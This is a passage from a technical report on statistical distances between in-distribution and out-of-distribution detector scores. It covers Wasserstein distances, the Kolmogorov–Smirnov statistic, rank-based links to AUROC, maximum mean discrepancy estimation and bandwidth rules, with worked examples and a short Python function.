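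The same reasoning applies to a published result from Tonin and colleagues. One of their baselines uses principal component analysis (PCA) to compress each image to a few components, then scores the image by the error that remains. With Fashion-MNIST as ID and SVHN as OOD, the AUROC was 51.4% and W1 was 0.468. If both sets of scores were normal with the same spread, that AUROC would mean a shift of only 0.05 standard deviations. W1 would then also be about 0.05, roughly a tenth of the reported value, assuming that Tonin and colleagues standardised the scores for their distances as they did for their plots. Most of the distance therefore probably comes from a difference in spread or shape. Their overlap coefficient, the area that the two density curves share, supports this reading, since it was only 0.52 and identical distributions would get 1.

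### W1 and W2

W1 belongs to a family of distances. The member of order p averages the gaps after raising them to the power p, then takes the p-th root. For scores, the sorted plan is optimal for every p from 1 upwards, so

W2 = √( ∫₀¹ (F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u))² du )

In the small sample, W2 is √((4 + 9 + 9 + 16)/4) = 3.08. W2 is never smaller than W1. Squaring gives the largest gaps more weight, so changing the top OOD score from 8 to 800 raises W1 to 201 and W2 to 398.

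Papers often call W2 simply "the Wasserstein distance", particularly when they use the closed form for normal distributions. In one dimension, that form is

W2 = √(Δ² + δ²)

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, give the formula for normal distributions in several dimensions. They apply it to simulated data, using a statistical model that summarises each input by two hidden factors. The formula is valid there because the model assumes that these factors are normal. Detector scores are often skewed and take little computation to sort, so there is little reason to replace them with a fitted normal curve.

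Doing so can also give a badly wrong answer for W1. The samples (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (−√2, 0, 0, √2) both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the normal formula gives 0, but W1 is 0.71. For the small sample with the top score at 800, the formula gives 398, about twice the true W1 of 201. For scores that aren't normal, √(Δ² + δ²) is a lower bound on W2, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and can be above or below W1. A paper that reports a Wasserstein distance should therefore state the order and whether the number comes from the scores or from fitted normals. In R, `wasserstein1d` uses order 1 unless the user changes p.

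### A guaranteed threshold for bounded scores

The largest vertical gap between F and G is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. It equals the largest absolute difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate at any single threshold.

If all the scores lie in an interval of length R, the region between the curves is no wider than R and no taller than the KS statistic. So W1 ≤ R × KS, and

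KS ≥ W1/R

*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) examines whether credit scores and similar ratings treat two groups of people alike. A small distance is desirable there, but the same mathematics applies to a detector's scores. The paper interprets W1/R as the expected absolute difference between the shares of the two groups that score above a threshold picked uniformly at random from the interval. The difference at the best threshold is therefore at least W1/R.

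In the small sample, W1/R is 3/7, or about 0.43, while the KS statistic is 0.75, reached at a threshold of 4. For a classifier with ten classes, the negative of the top softmax probability lies between −1 and −0.1, so R is 0.9. If W1 on such scores is 0.45, the two rates must differ by at least 0.5 at some threshold.

A wrongly oriented detector has the same guarantee, since the larger gap can occur where OOD inputs score lower. Only the area where F is above G corresponds to the intended direction. That area is (W1 + Δ)/2, where Δ is the difference of means, so some threshold has a detection rate that exceeds the false-alarm rate by at least (W1 + Δ)/(2R). In the example with equal means, W1/R is 2/7 = 0.29, but the guarantee in the intended direction is 0.14.

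W1/R is only a lower bound on the KS statistic, so detection can be perfect even when W1/R is small. For example, if every ID score is 0.49 and every OOD score is 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, W1/R is 0.02 and the KS statistic is 1. Using the range of the observed scores for R tightens the bound, raising it to 1 in this example, but W1/R is then the min-max distance, which a single extreme score can shrink. Unbounded scores, such as the energy, have no fixed R, so a large W1 alone doesn't guarantee that any threshold separates the samples well.

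Caron and colleagues cite a similar bound that uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of scores. A bound on the KS statistic is more useful for a detector, because the set that attains the total variation distance may be a band in the middle of the scale or two separate tails, and a detector with one threshold can't flag only those scores.

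Even a large KS statistic does not identify the operating point. A value of 0.5 could come from a detector that catches half of the OOD inputs with no false alarms, or from one that catches all of them but also flags half of the ID inputs. The second detector might be useless at the FPR95 threshold.

### Ranks and the ROC curve

W1 is linked to AUROC when one replaces the scores with their ranks. A score's rank is its position, counting from 1, when all n + m scores are sorted together, with tied scores given the average of their positions. Dividing the ranks by n + m puts them between 0 and 1.

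Write A for the AUROC. The rank of an OOD score, before the division, is the number of ID scores below it plus its rank among the OOD scores, with an ID score at a tie counting one half. On average, an OOD score has nA ID scores below it, and its average rank among the OOD scores is (m + 1)/2. The same count for ID scores uses 1 − A instead of A:

mean OOD rank = nA + (m + 1)/2

mean ID rank = m(1 − A) + (n + 1)/2

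Subtracting the second from the first leaves (n + m)(A − ½). After the division by n + m, the difference between the mean ranks is exactly AUROC − ½. Because W1 is at least the absolute difference of means,

W1 on ranks ≥ |AUROC − ½|

In the small sample, the ID scores have ranks 1, 2, 3.5 and 5, and the OOD scores have ranks 3.5, 6, 7 and 8. The mean ranks are 2.875 and 6.125. Their difference divided by 8 is 0.406, which equals the AUROC of 0.906 minus 0.5. F and G don't cross, so W1 on ranks is also 0.406. Rescaling the ranks so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1 multiplies the result by (n + m)/(n + m − 1). This adds 14% with eight scores and almost nothing with thousands.

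The two sides of the inequality differ, for example, when one group has scores 3, 4, 5, 6 and the other has 1, 2, 7, 8. The AUROC is 0.5, so the lower limit is 0, but every sorted gap is two ranks out of eight, so W1 on ranks is 0.25. This is the total area between the ROC curve and the diagonal, counting areas on both sides as positive. AUROC − ½ is the area above the diagonal minus the area below it, and here the two are equal. Becker and colleagues prove this relation between W1 and the ROC curve for continuous distributions, using the ranks within one group. Pooled ranks give the same area because swapping the two groups only reflects the curve across the diagonal. In small samples of unequal size, the two calculations can differ slightly when F and G cross.

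Ramdas and colleagues had published a similar link in 2015. They start from the ordinal dominance curve, G(F⁻¹(t)), which is the ROC curve with its axes reversed, and treat it as the quantile function of a distribution between 0 and 1. The W1 distance from that distribution to the uniform one is the area between the curve and the diagonal. In their ROC formula, F is the distribution function of the group that should score higher, which in this report is the OOD group. They wanted a test whose behaviour, when both samples come from the same source, doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed, as it does with the ordinary W1.

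W1 computed on ranks reaches its maximum of ½ when the samples are perfectly separated, and in that case it gives no more information than AUROC. *A Bipartite Ranking Approach to the Two-Sample Problem* (2023) points out that every summary of the ROC curve depends only on ranks, so nobody can recover the W1 of the raw scores from a published curve.

Raw scores and ranks also weight the thresholds differently. On raw scores, each stretch of the scale counts in proportion to its length, while on ranks it counts in proportion to the number of scores in it. Becker and colleagues compared the two for a model that predicts which people earn more than $50,000 a year. Among people who did earn that much, the distance between women's and men's scores was 0.161 on raw scores, as a share of the range, and 0.107 on ranks. Among the others, it was 0.118 and 0.164. The high earners therefore had the larger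 distance on raw scores but the smaller one on ranks. Most people in the data had low scores, so a gap at the low end of the scale counted for more on ranks.

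## Computing and reading the maximum mean discrepancy

W1 depends on how far scores have to move, whereas MMD depends on how similar they are. The Gaussian kernel defines the similarity of two scores:

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/(2σ²))

Equal scores have a similarity of 1, scores one bandwidth σ apart have a similarity of 0.61, and scores three bandwidths apart have a similarity of 0.01. The next section covers how to choose σ. The small sample below uses σ = 2 unless stated otherwise.

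### From similarities to a distance

If both samples come from the same source, an ID score is on average as similar to an OOD score as it is to another ID score. If the sources differ, the similarity across the samples falls short of the similarity within them. MMD² measures the shortfall. With X and X′ as two independent ID scores and Y and Y′ as two independent OOD scores,

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

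In *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) give two ways to estimate this from samples. One of them, the unbiased estimate, averages the similarity over all pairs of different inputs. For the small sample, with ID scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 and OOD scores 3, 5, 6 and 8, the averages are as follows.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Sum of similarities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
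| Two ID scores | 6 | 4.185 | 0.6975 |
| Two OOD scores | 6 | 2.789 | 0.4648 |
| One of each | 16 | 6.624 | 0.4140 |

The unbiased MMD² is 0.6975 + 0.4648 − 2 × 0.4140, or about 0.334.

The biased estimate also pairs every score with itself, which adds similarities of 1 to the two averages within the samples. They rise to 0.7732 and 0.5986, the average across the samples stays the same, and the result is 0.544. If a and b are the two averages without self-pairs, and there are n ID and m OOD scores, then

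biased MMD² = unbiased MMD² + (1 − a)/n + (1 − b)/m

With 10,000 scores in each sample, the two estimates differ by at most 0.0002, but the choice between them matters with small samples. Suppose each sample holds 50 scores from the same source, and two scores from that source have an average similarity of 0.7. The biased MMD² is then 0.012 on average, and its square root is about 0.11, although the true distance is 0.

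In Python, with both samples as NumPy arrays, the unbiased estimate takes a few lines:

```
def mmd2(x, y, s):
    k = lambda a, b: np.exp(-(a[:, None] - b)**2 / (2*s*s))
    n, m = len(x), len(y)
    within_id = (k(x, x).sum() - n) / (n*(n-1))
    within_ood = (k(y, y).sum() - m) / (m*(m-1))
    return within_id + within_ood - 2*k(x, y).mean()
```

Code that computes the maximum mean discrepancy should return 0.334 for the small sample with s = 2. Some code takes γ = 1/(2σ²) instead of the bandwidth σ. For σ = 2, the correct input is then γ = 0.125, and entering 2 would set the bandwidth to 0.5.

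### Negative estimates, and MMD against MMD²

The unbiased estimate of MMD² can be negative even when the code is correct. If the true value is zero, the estimate must sometimes fall below zero to average zero. It can also be negative when the samples clearly differ. With σ = 0.1, the only two different inputs in the small sample with any noticeable similarity are the ID score 3 and the OOD score 3, so the unbiased MMD² is 0 + 0 − 2 × 1/16 = −0.125, while the biased one is 0.375. By the formula above, the unbiased estimate cannot be lower than −(1/n + 1/m), so a value of −0.05 from samples of 10,000 would mean there is a mistake in the code.

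Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, use MMD² to compare real and generated medical images and set negative estimates to zero, which they acknowledge adds a slight upward bias when the true value is near zero. This bias is harmless in a table of large distances. But estimates from many repeated runs should be averaged before setting any negative value to zero, because otherwise the average is positive even when the true value is zero.

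For the small sample, a column headed "MMD" could contain 0.334, 0.544, or their square roots, 0.578 and 0.737. The notation in the original paper makes these easy to confuse, because Gretton and colleagues write the biased estimate as a square root and the unbiased one as a square. They even have to square one of their test thresholds to compare it with the other. A value between 1.42 and 2 must be MMD², because MMD can't exceed √2, but a smaller value could be either.

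When the kernel is wide, doubling the gap between the means doubles MMD but quadruples MMD², so a claim that one detector separates the samples "four times better" depends on which was reported. The triangle inequality, which the check on training and held-out scores relies on, holds for MMD but not for MMD². For example, if three sources have scores with means 0, 1 and 2, a wide kernel gives MMD² values in the ratio 1 to 1 to 4, and the largest exceeds the sum of the other two.

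### The distance between two mean vectors

The formula for MMD² has the form of a squared length, |u − v|² = u·u + v·v − 2u·v. The vectors u and v come from representing each score x as a bell-shaped curve centred on x. If the curves have a standard deviation of σ/√2 and a suitable height, the integral of the product of any two equals the kernel value k(x, y). The kernel is thus an inner product of curves, each treated as a vector with infinitely many coordinates.

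Averaging the curves of all ID scores gives one mean vector, averaging those of the OOD scores gives another, and MMD is the distance between the two. This is where the "mean" in the name comes from. Each average is also, up to a constant, a smoothed histogram of the scores, which statisticians call a Parzen window estimate. Gretton and colleagues show that the squared distance between two such estimates is a special case of the biased MMD². For the Gaussian kernel, working out the constant gives

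MMD² = σ√(2π) ∫ (f̃(t) − g̃(t))² dt

where f̃ and g̃ are the ID and OOD densities after smoothing with a normal curve of standard deviation σ/√2. So one can picture MMD² by drawing the two smoothed histograms and squaring the vertical gap between them.

Unlike W1, the MMD does not measure how far apart two separate humps are. If the top OOD score in the small sample moves from 8 to 800, W1 rises from 3 to 201, but the unbiased MMD² falls from 0.334 to 0.196. The score was already too far from most ID scores to be similar to them, so moving it barely changes the average similarity between the samples. But it is no longer similar to the OOD scores 5 and 6, which lowers the average similarity within the OOD sample.

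### The largest difference in averages

Gretton and colleagues give an equivalent definition of MMD. It is the largest difference, over a class of functions, between a function's average over the ID scores and its average over the OOD scores. For the Gaussian kernel, the class consists of all functions of length at most 1 that are weighted sums of bell curves with standard deviation σ, or limits of such sums. These functions are smooth, stay between −1 and 1, and are never steeper than 1/σ.

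Other distances fit the same definition with other classes. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, list several. W1 uses all functions with a slope of at most 1, and the KS statistic uses step functions, which switch between 0 and 1 at a single threshold. Because every function in the MMD class has a slope of at most 1/σ, it follows that

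MMD ≤ W1/σ

In the small sample, the biased MMD is 0.737 and W1/σ is 1.5.

The function that attains the maximum is called the witness function. It is proportional to the ID average of k(x, t) minus the OOD average of k(y, t), so it is positive where ID scores are denser and negative where OOD scores are denser. The unscaled curve averages 0.359 over the small sample's ID scores and −0.185 over its OOD scores. The difference between these averages is 0.544, the biased MMD². Dividing the curve by its length, 0.737, brings it into the class and makes the difference 0.737, the biased MMD.

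Plotting the witness function shows where on the score axis the two samples differ, which the value of the maximum mean discrepancy doesn't show. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a normal and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, so the witness function is negative in the centre and in both tails, and positive in between.

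### Why only identical distributions have a distance of zero

In that example, comparing means and variances would show no difference. Neither would the MMD with a polynomial kernel of degree two, which Gretton and colleagues note is zero for any two distributions with equal means and variances. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. Kernels with this property are called characteristic. According to the review *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a distribution's mean vector under a characteristic kernel captures all the information about the distribution.

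This follows from writing MMD² as an average over frequencies. For each frequency ω, let D(ω) be the squared difference between the ID and OOD means of cos(ωX), plus the squared difference between their means of sin(ωX). MMD² is the average of D(ω) when ω is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ. That distribution gives some weight to every range of frequencies, so MMD² can be zero only if the means agree at every frequency, which implies that the two distributions are the same. More generally, Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that a bounded, continuous kernel that depends only on x − y is characteristic exactly when its Fourier transform gives weight to every range of frequencies.

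But the weight shrinks quickly once ω is well above 1/σ, so differences on a scale much finer than σ add little to the MMD. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that there are always distributions that differ substantially but have an MMD arbitrarily close to zero. Such an MMD is indistinguishable from zero with finite samples.

### Range, and the formula for normal scores

Gaussian similarities lie between 0 and 1, so the average similarity within each sample is at most 1, and the average between the samples is at least 0. MMD² therefore lies between 0 and 2, and MMD between 0 and about 1.414. MMD² gets close to 2 only if the scores within each sample are close together compared with σ and the two samples are many multiples of σ apart.

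For normal scores there is a closed form. Briol, Gessner and colleagues (2025), in *A Dictionary of Closed-Form Kernel Mean Embeddings*, collect the integrals it needs. With standard deviations σ_F and σ_G, and Δ for the difference between the means, they combine to

MMD² = σ/√(σ² + 2σ_F²) + σ/√(σ² + 2σ_G²) − (2σ/S) · exp(−Δ²/(2S²))

where S² = σ² + σ_F² + σ_G². The first two terms are the average similarities within the samples and the third is twice the average similarity across them.

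Suppose both standard deviations and σ are 1. If the OOD mean is 4 above the ID mean, the AUROC is 0.998 and MMD² is 1.07. Moving the OOD mean to 40 above the ID mean raises W1 tenfold, but MMD² only reaches 1.15, its ceiling for these spreads and this σ. With σ = 0.1, the ceiling would be 0.14. An MMD² of 0.14 can therefore mean perfect separation, but a reader can't tell without knowing σ.

The next table shows the formula's results for the three OOD distributions from the section on W1. The ID scores again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

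| OOD mean | OOD standard deviation | MMD², σ = 0.1 | MMD², σ = 1 | MMD², σ = 10 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0311 | 0.177 | 0.0097 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0250 | 0.159 | 0.0099 | 0.673 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.0309 | 0.204 | 0.0038 | 0.500 |

A different distribution has the largest MMD² at each bandwidth. With σ = 1, the detector with the largest MMD² ranks inputs no better than chance.

### Very wide and very narrow kernels

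When σ is much larger than the gaps between scores, the kernel is close to 1 − (x − y)²/(2σ²). Putting this into the formula for MMD² cancels the ones, and the variances cancel too. What remains is

MMD² ≈ Δ²/σ²

With a very wide kernel, MMD thus measures almost the same thing as the difference between the means. In the table, this predicts 0.01 for the first two rows at σ = 10, close to the exact values. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, 2026) also derives the next term. For normal scores with equal means, it is 3(σ_F² − σ_G²)²/(4σ⁴), so the effect of a difference in spread shrinks as 1/σ⁴, faster than the 1/σ² for a difference in means.

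They also tested how much this matters in practice, on vectors of 128 to 2,048 numbers that neural networks compute from music, audio and images. With 780 samples on each side and σ set to the median distance between points, a test based on MMD detected a small shift of the mean in all 20 runs. A rotation that left the mean and the total variance unchanged moved the distribution at least as far in W2, but the test detected it in at most 4 of 20 runs. Detector scores lie on a line and can't rotate, so this failure doesn't directly apply to them. The test also detected a uniform contraction of the points in every run, which is closer to a change that detector scores can undergo. At this bandwidth, the kernel was therefore still narrow enough for the test to detect a change in spread.

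At the other extreme, a very narrow kernel smooths the densities so little that f̃ and g̃ are almost the same as the densities f and g themselves. Then

MMD² ≈ σ√(2π) ∫ (f(t) − g(t))² dt

This approximation goes to zero as σ goes to zero, whatever the two densities are. For the first row of the table, it gives 0.0313 at σ = 0.1, while the exact value is 0.0311.

If no scores are tied, the unbiased estimate tends to zero as σ approaches 0, while the biased estimate tends to 1/n + 1/m because each score is then similar only to itself. Gretton and colleagues' statement that the empirical MMD is zero at σ = 0 is therefore true only of the unbiased estimate. Very narrow kernels are also poor at detecting real differences. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski reduced σ² to a hundredth of the median squared distance, their test found the mean shift in the music and audio vectors in at most 4 of 20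 runs.

When scores share exact values, such as top probabilities rounded to 1, they have no density at those values, and MMD² does not tend to zero as σ shrinks. If 90% of the ID scores and 60% of the OOD scores are exactly −1 and no other values repeat, the limit is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09.

### A good acceptance region, but perhaps no good threshold

A large MMD guarantees that some rule separates the two kinds of input, because it implies a large total variation distance (TV), which is the largest difference in probability over all sets of scores.

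Let TV be δ. The two distributions then have a common part with weight 1 − δ. The rest of F is a distribution P with weight δ, and the rest of G is a distribution Q with weight δ. In the difference between the mean vectors the common part cancels, which leaves δ times the difference between the mean vectors of P and Q. So the MMD between F and G is δ times the MMD between P and Q, and that is at most √2. Therefore

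TV ≥ MMD/√2

Sriperumbudur and colleagues define total variation so that it is twice as large, and under their definition the bound is √2 · MMD.

Suppose the true MMD is 0.7. Then a detector that accepts exactly the scores where the ID density is higher than the OOD density has an acceptance rate for ID inputs at least 49 percentage points above its acceptance rate for OOD inputs. These scores need not all lie on one side of a threshold.

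For example, let half of the ID scores be 0 and half 20, and let half of the OOD scores be 10 and half 30. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.5 within each sample and practically 0 across them, so MMD² is 1. By the bound, some region has a difference of at least 0.71, and the region of scores near 0 and near 20 has a difference of 1. But no single threshold achieves a difference above 0.5. Flagging scores above 0 catches every OOD input but also half of the ID inputs, and flagging only scores above 20 avoids the ID inputs but misses half of the OOD inputs.

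If the scores lie in an interval of length R, MMD does imply something about thresholds. Since MMD is at most W1/σ and W1 is at most R times the KS statistic,

KS ≥ σ · MMD/R

This is never better than the bound W1/R from the previous section. For the small sample it gives 0.21, about half of the 0.43 from W1.

The bound on total variation has no converse, so a small MMD doesn't mean that the distributions overlap. *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* (2017) proves that characteristic kernels can't reliably tell apart distributions that are far apart in total variation. For example, if one sample has continuous scores and the other has the same scores rounded to two decimals, the total variation distance is 1, because the set of two-decimal numbers contains all of the second distribution and none of the first. Rounding moves each score by at most 0.005,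 so with σ = 2 the MMD is at most 0.0025. Here the MMD is more useful than the total variation distance for judging a detector.

### The energy distance

The energy distance avoids the choice of σ by using ordinary distances between scores in place of similarities:

energy distance = 2 E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

The energy distance has the same formula as MMD², with −|x − y| in place of the kernel. *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (Ni and Huo, 2024) treats the two as one family because a suitable kernel built from distances turns MMD into the energy distance.

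For scores on a line, it is closely related to W1. As in the proof for W1, |x − y| is the total length of the thresholds between x and y. A threshold t lies between an ID and an OOD score with probability F(1 − G) + G(1 − F), between two ID scores with probability 2F(1 − F), and between two OOD scores with probability 2G(1 − G). Doubling the first and subtracting the other two leaves 2(F − G)², so

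energy distance = 2 ∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt

For the small sample, squaring the gaps in the table of rectangles gives a total area of 1.5 and an energy distance of 3, which happens to equal W1. Moving the top score to 800 raises the energy distance to 102, about half of W1. The energy distance needs no bandwidth, but it is in the units of the score, like W1, so we still have to choose a scale.

Squaring gives tall gaps between F and G more weight than long, shallow ones. Because |F − G| never exceeds the KS statistic, the energy distance is at most 2 · KS · W1, and so

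KS ≥ energy distance/(2 · W1)

The bound on the KS statistic also holds for unbounded scores, where W1 alone gives no guarantee. For the small sample, the bound is 0.5. It is useful when a paper publishes only the two distances, since anyone who has the scores can compute the KS statistic directly.

### Computing time

MMD needs one kernel value for each pair of scores. With 60,000 ID and 10,000 OOD scores, that is about 2.45 billion pairs, and a full table of 70,000 by 70,000 values in 64-bit arithmetic takes 39 gigabytes. The short function above would run out of memory on most computers. Adding up the kernel values in blocks avoids this problem but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

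Gretton and colleagues offer an estimate whose computing time grows only in proportion to the sample size. It takes two ID and two OOD scores at a time, computes k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁), and averages the results. It is unbiased but very noisy. On the small sample it gives 0.655 with the scores in their listed order and 0.520 with the OOD list reversed, compared with 0.334 from all pairs. Sutherland, Tung and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, report that a test based on it often needs m² samples to match the full estimate with m. By that rule, a test using this estimate on 10,000 scores would perform about as well as one using the full estimate on 100. Drawing 2,000 scores at random from each sample and using all their pairs makes better use of the same data.

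*A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels* (Song and Chen, 2021) reviews faster alternatives. One splits the samples into blocks and averages the blocks' MMD² values. This is less noisy than the linear estimate, but its original form requires samples of equal size. Others compare the mean vectors at only a few chosen points, but tuning those points made them slower in practice. With 10,000 samples of 100 numbers on each side, two of these methods took 20 and 55 seconds, the block method took 4.4 seconds, and Song and Chen's own test took 0.27 seconds. Their test is meant to decide whether two samples differ, but it does not produce an MMD to report in a table.

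Detector scores are single numbers, which allows a simpler shortcut. One can round every score to a grid with steps of σ/100, count the ID and OOD scores at each grid point, and compute the kernel only between grid points, weighted by the counts. Rounding moves each score by at most σ/200, so it changes the biased MMD by at most 0.01, and usually by far less. If the scores span 40 bandwidths, the grid has about 4,000 points, so covering all pairs takes about 16 million kernel values, however many scores there are. The energy distance needs no shortcut because it can be computed by sorting the scores once.

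## Choosing the kernel bandwidth

The value of MMD² depends on the bandwidth σ as well as on the scores, and papers set σ in several ways. Most compute it from the distances between pairs of scores. This keeps the kernel from being far too wide or narrow, but two detectors, or two OOD datasets, rarely get the same kernel as a result.

### The rules in use

The median heuristic sets σ to the median distance between pairs of points. According to Sutherland and colleagues, MMD tests most commonly take this median over the pooled samples. In *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017), Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa could trace the heuristic back no further than 2009. Their version, also called the median heuristic, sets 2σ² to the median squared distance, which makes σ smaller by a factor of √2.

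In the ODIN paper, Liang and colleagues use a third version of the rule, setting 2σ² to the median of the unsquared distances. They cite Sutherland and colleagues for the method, although that paper sets σ, not 2σ², to the median distance. Tonin and colleagues set 2σ² to the mean distance.

The distances used to set the bandwidth can also come from only one sample. *Gram-MMD* (Napolitano and Nguyen, 2026) compares sets of images with a reference set of real photographs and takes the median distance over pairs of reference images. For a detector, the ID scores would be the reference.

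The next table shows the results of six rules on the small sample, with ID scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 and OOD scores 3, 5, 6 and 8. The 28 pairwise distances between the pooled scores have a median of 2 and a mean of 2.71. The last column shows the results when every score is multiplied by ten.

| Rule | σ | Unbiased MMD² | Unbiased MMD², scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = pooled median distance | 2 | 0.334 | 0.334 |
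| σ = pooled mean distance | 2.71 | 0.348 | 0.348 |
| σ = median distance between ID scores | 1.5 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
| 2σ² = pooled median squared distance | 1.41 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| 2σ² = pooled median distance | 1 | 0.094 | −0.123 |
| 2σ² = pooled mean distance | 1.16 | 0.152 | −0.118 |

Software that takes γ = 1/(2σ²) as its parameter makes these rules even easier to confuse. If D is the median distance, the first rule gives γ = 1/(2D²), the fourth gives 1/D², and the fifth gives 1/D. For the small sample, these are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. A paper that mentions only "the median heuristic" could have used any of these rules, so it should report σ and the unit of the scores.

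### Why the distance has to be squared

The last two rules in the table fail because they set a squared quantity, 2σ², equal to an unsquared one. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the distances by 10 but σ by only √10 (about 3.2), so the kernel becomes about 3.2 times narrower relative to the scores. In the small sample, the estimate then turns negative for the same reason as with σ = 0.1 in the previous section. Dividing the scores by 10 makes the kernel wider relative to the scores and raises the estimate to 0.327. The same detector on the same inputs can thus have an MMD² of −0.123, 0.094 or 0.327, depending on the unit of the scores.

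Under the rule 2σ² = D, the ratio of the bandwidth to the median distance is

σ/D = 1/√(2D)

The rule agrees with the ordinary median rule only if D is 0.5. A detector that outputs probabilities might have a median distance of 0.05, which makes σ about 3.2 times the median distance. A detector that outputs energies might have a median distance of 5, which makes σ about 0.32 times the median distance. Relative to the median distance, the first detector's kernel is ten times as wide as the second's.

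Liang and colleagues applied the rule to images rather than scores, but the problem is the same. Storing pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255 instead of fractions from 0 to 1 would make the kernel about 16 times narrower relative to the distances between images. They may have meant squared distances, in which case their rule is the same as that of Garreau and colleagues and the unit has no effect.

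The unsquared rule, which sets 2σ² to the mean distance between pairs, does little harm if the scores have unit variance. The mean squared distance is then about 2, so the mean distance is at most about √2 and σ is at most about 0.84. But anyone who standardises the scores first might as well choose a fixed σ, which is simpler to report.

### Two tight clusters

Rules that set σ to a distance pass the test of units, but they have another weakness, which shows most clearly when a detector works extremely well. Suppose that all ID scores lie close together, all OOD scores lie close together, and the two clusters are a distance L apart. Similarities within a cluster are then almost 1, and those across the clusters are almost exp(−L²/(2σ²)), so

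MMD² ≈ 2 − 2 exp(−L²/(2σ²))

With n scores in each cluster, there are n² pairs across the clusters and n(n − 1) pairs within them. Slightly more than half of all pairs therefore lie across the gap, and the median distance is about L. Setting σ = L gives

MMD² ≈ 2 − 2 exp(−1/2) = 0.79

L has dropped out of the result. Doubling the gap doubles the bandwidth, and MMD² stays the same.

The mean distance is about L/2, because half of the distances are about L and the other half are almost 0. Setting σ = L/2 gives

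MMD² ≈ 2 − 2 exp(−2) = 1.73

The two rules thus give very different values for the same scores, and neither value increases as the gap widens.

Real clusters have some spread, so each sample in the next table contains 1,000 scores from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The AUROC is 0.92 at a gap of 2, 0.998 at a gap of 4, and rounds to 1.000 at gaps of 10 or more. The table gives expected values of MMD², and the value for an actual pair of samples would usually be within a few hundredths of these.

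| Gap between the means | σ from the median rule | MMD², σ = median | MMD², σ = mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| 20 | 15.3 | 1.13 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 95 | 0.85 | 1.72 |
| 1,000 | 995 | 0.79 | 1.73 |

Under the median rule, MMD² rises at first and then falls by about half, although the detector separates the samples better in each successive row. At a gap of 10, the median distance is about halfway between the short distances within the clusters and the long ones across them. At larger gaps, the median stays about 4.7 below the gap, so σ grows from about half of the gap to almost all of it, and the kernel similarity between the two clusters increases. The mean rule doesn't have this problem here, because the mean distance stays near half of the gap.

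### Unequal samples

The median rule also depends on the numbers of ID and OOD scores. With n ID scores and m OOD scores, there are nm pairs across the clusters and n(n − 1)/2 + m(m − 1)/2 pairs within them. Subtracting the first from the second leaves

((n − m)² − (n + m))/2

Once (n − m)² exceeds n + m, more than half the pairs lie within a cluster, and the median drops from a distance across the gap to a distance within a cluster. With 1,000 ID scores and 1,045 OOD scores, (n − m)² is 2,025 and n + m is 2,045, so the median is still about L. With one more OOD score, (n − m)² is 2,116 and n + m is 2,046, so the median drops. For normal clusters with a gap of 1,000 standard deviations, adding that score raises MMD² from 0.79 to above 1.9.

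| ID scores | OOD scores | MMD², σ = median | MMD², σ = mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.71 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 1.38 | 2.00 |

All four rows describe the same perfect detector. The mean rule changes gradually with the sample sizes, while the median rule jumps and then declines. Benchmarks often compare one ID sample with OOD datasets of different sizes, so some of the variation in a column of MMD² values can come from sample size alone.

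A single extreme score can make the mean rule's bandwidth far too large. Moving the top OOD score in the small sample from 8 to 800 raises the mean pooled distance from 2.71 to 201. At that bandwidth, the kernel value between any two of the seven ordinary scores is close to 1, and the unbiased MMD² drops from 0.348 to 0.0001. The same change raises the median distance only from 2 to 2.5, and MMD² under the median rule falls from 0.334 to 0.189.

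Ties can also break the median rule. If more than about 71% of the scores are equal, more than half of the pairs have a distance of 0, because 0.71² is just over 0.5. The median is then 0, and the kernel is undefined. This can happen with softmax probabilities that the computer has rounded to 1. In the 16-bit example from the section on preparing scores, a median over ID pairs would be 0.

### What Garreau and colleagues proved

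The theory of Garreau and colleagues explains why the median can be so unstable. They assume that a fixed share α of the points comes from one distribution and the rest from another. As the sample grows, the squared distances between pairs follow a mixture of three distributions, one for each type of pair. A share α² of the pairs lies within the first sample, (1 − α)² within the second, and 2α(1 − α) across the two.

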